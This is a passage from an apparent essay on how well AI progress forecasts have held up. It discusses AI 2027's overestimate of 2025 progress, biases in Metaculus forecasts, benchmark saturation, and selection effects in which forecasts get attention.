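*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. It assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the quantitative measures had together advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later revised this to "more like 75%". Progress expected within a year would take about 18 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 16 months at 75%.

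The group judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. This is weaker evidence because the group graded its own predictions, and descriptions of what agents can do are easier to mark generously than numbers are. The result still matters because this scenario allowed for faster progress but overestimated it. The errors in the MATH and METR forecasts don't justify adding a fixed amount of acceleration to every trend.

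One forecaster's predictions for 2026, checked at mid-year in *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026), show how progress can differ between tasks in a single year. AI systems had already met the lower target for mathematics by solving the hardest problem in that July's International Mathematical Olympiad, and several got perfect scores. They had clearly not met the upper target for writing games, which was producing ten hours of excellent play from a one-paragraph request. The two targets were not equally ambitious, so this doesn't prove that AI is improving more slowly at creative work than at mathematics.

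### Do the errors follow changes of method?

The largest underestimates, for MATH, plain coding agents and METR's horizons, all came when models began to solve problems differently, so a new method seems to make very large errors more likely. But forecasters also mispredicted MMLU scores twice when the method had stayed the same, and they overestimated progress on altered images, so new methods don't seem to be the only cause of error.

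Forecasts of averages have a better record, as Owen's backtests showed, but an average can look accurate just because the errors in its parts cancel out. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), which reviews forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned, found that Metaculus showed no bias across all the questions together. But it had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The lack of overall bias would therefore have been little help to someone forecasting a single benchmark.

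There are also fewer independent cases than forecasts. Hypermind, Samotsvety and the superforecasters were all surprised by the same Minerva result, so their forecasts count as one case. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how reliable forecasters are. It also notes that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so a benchmark may no longer measure progress by the time a five-year forecast can be checked.

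Failed forecasts are better known than successful ones. If 20% of forecasts failed badly, and people wrote about half of those but only a tenth of the rest, failures would make up 56% of the forecasts written about. The choice of questions can also introduce bias. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people run by the AI Digest, a website about AI. The survey ran while OpenAI was announcing its reasoning model o3, so forecasts from before and after the news can be compared. But according to Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress*, the survey was meant to help track a worldview like that of *AI 2027*, so its questions are not a random sample of what AI might do.

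Almost none of these cases tests whether a trend in one task family predicts performance in another. The forecasters mostly predicted a benchmark from its own history or from a measure of general ability. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example of why predicting across task families is harder. In 2013, someone could have used the trend in speech recognition to estimate speech scores for 2015, but not to predict that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016. To test whether software results predict bookkeeping performance, a forecaster would have to publish a bookkeeping prediction based only on software results, then wait for someone to measure the outcome.
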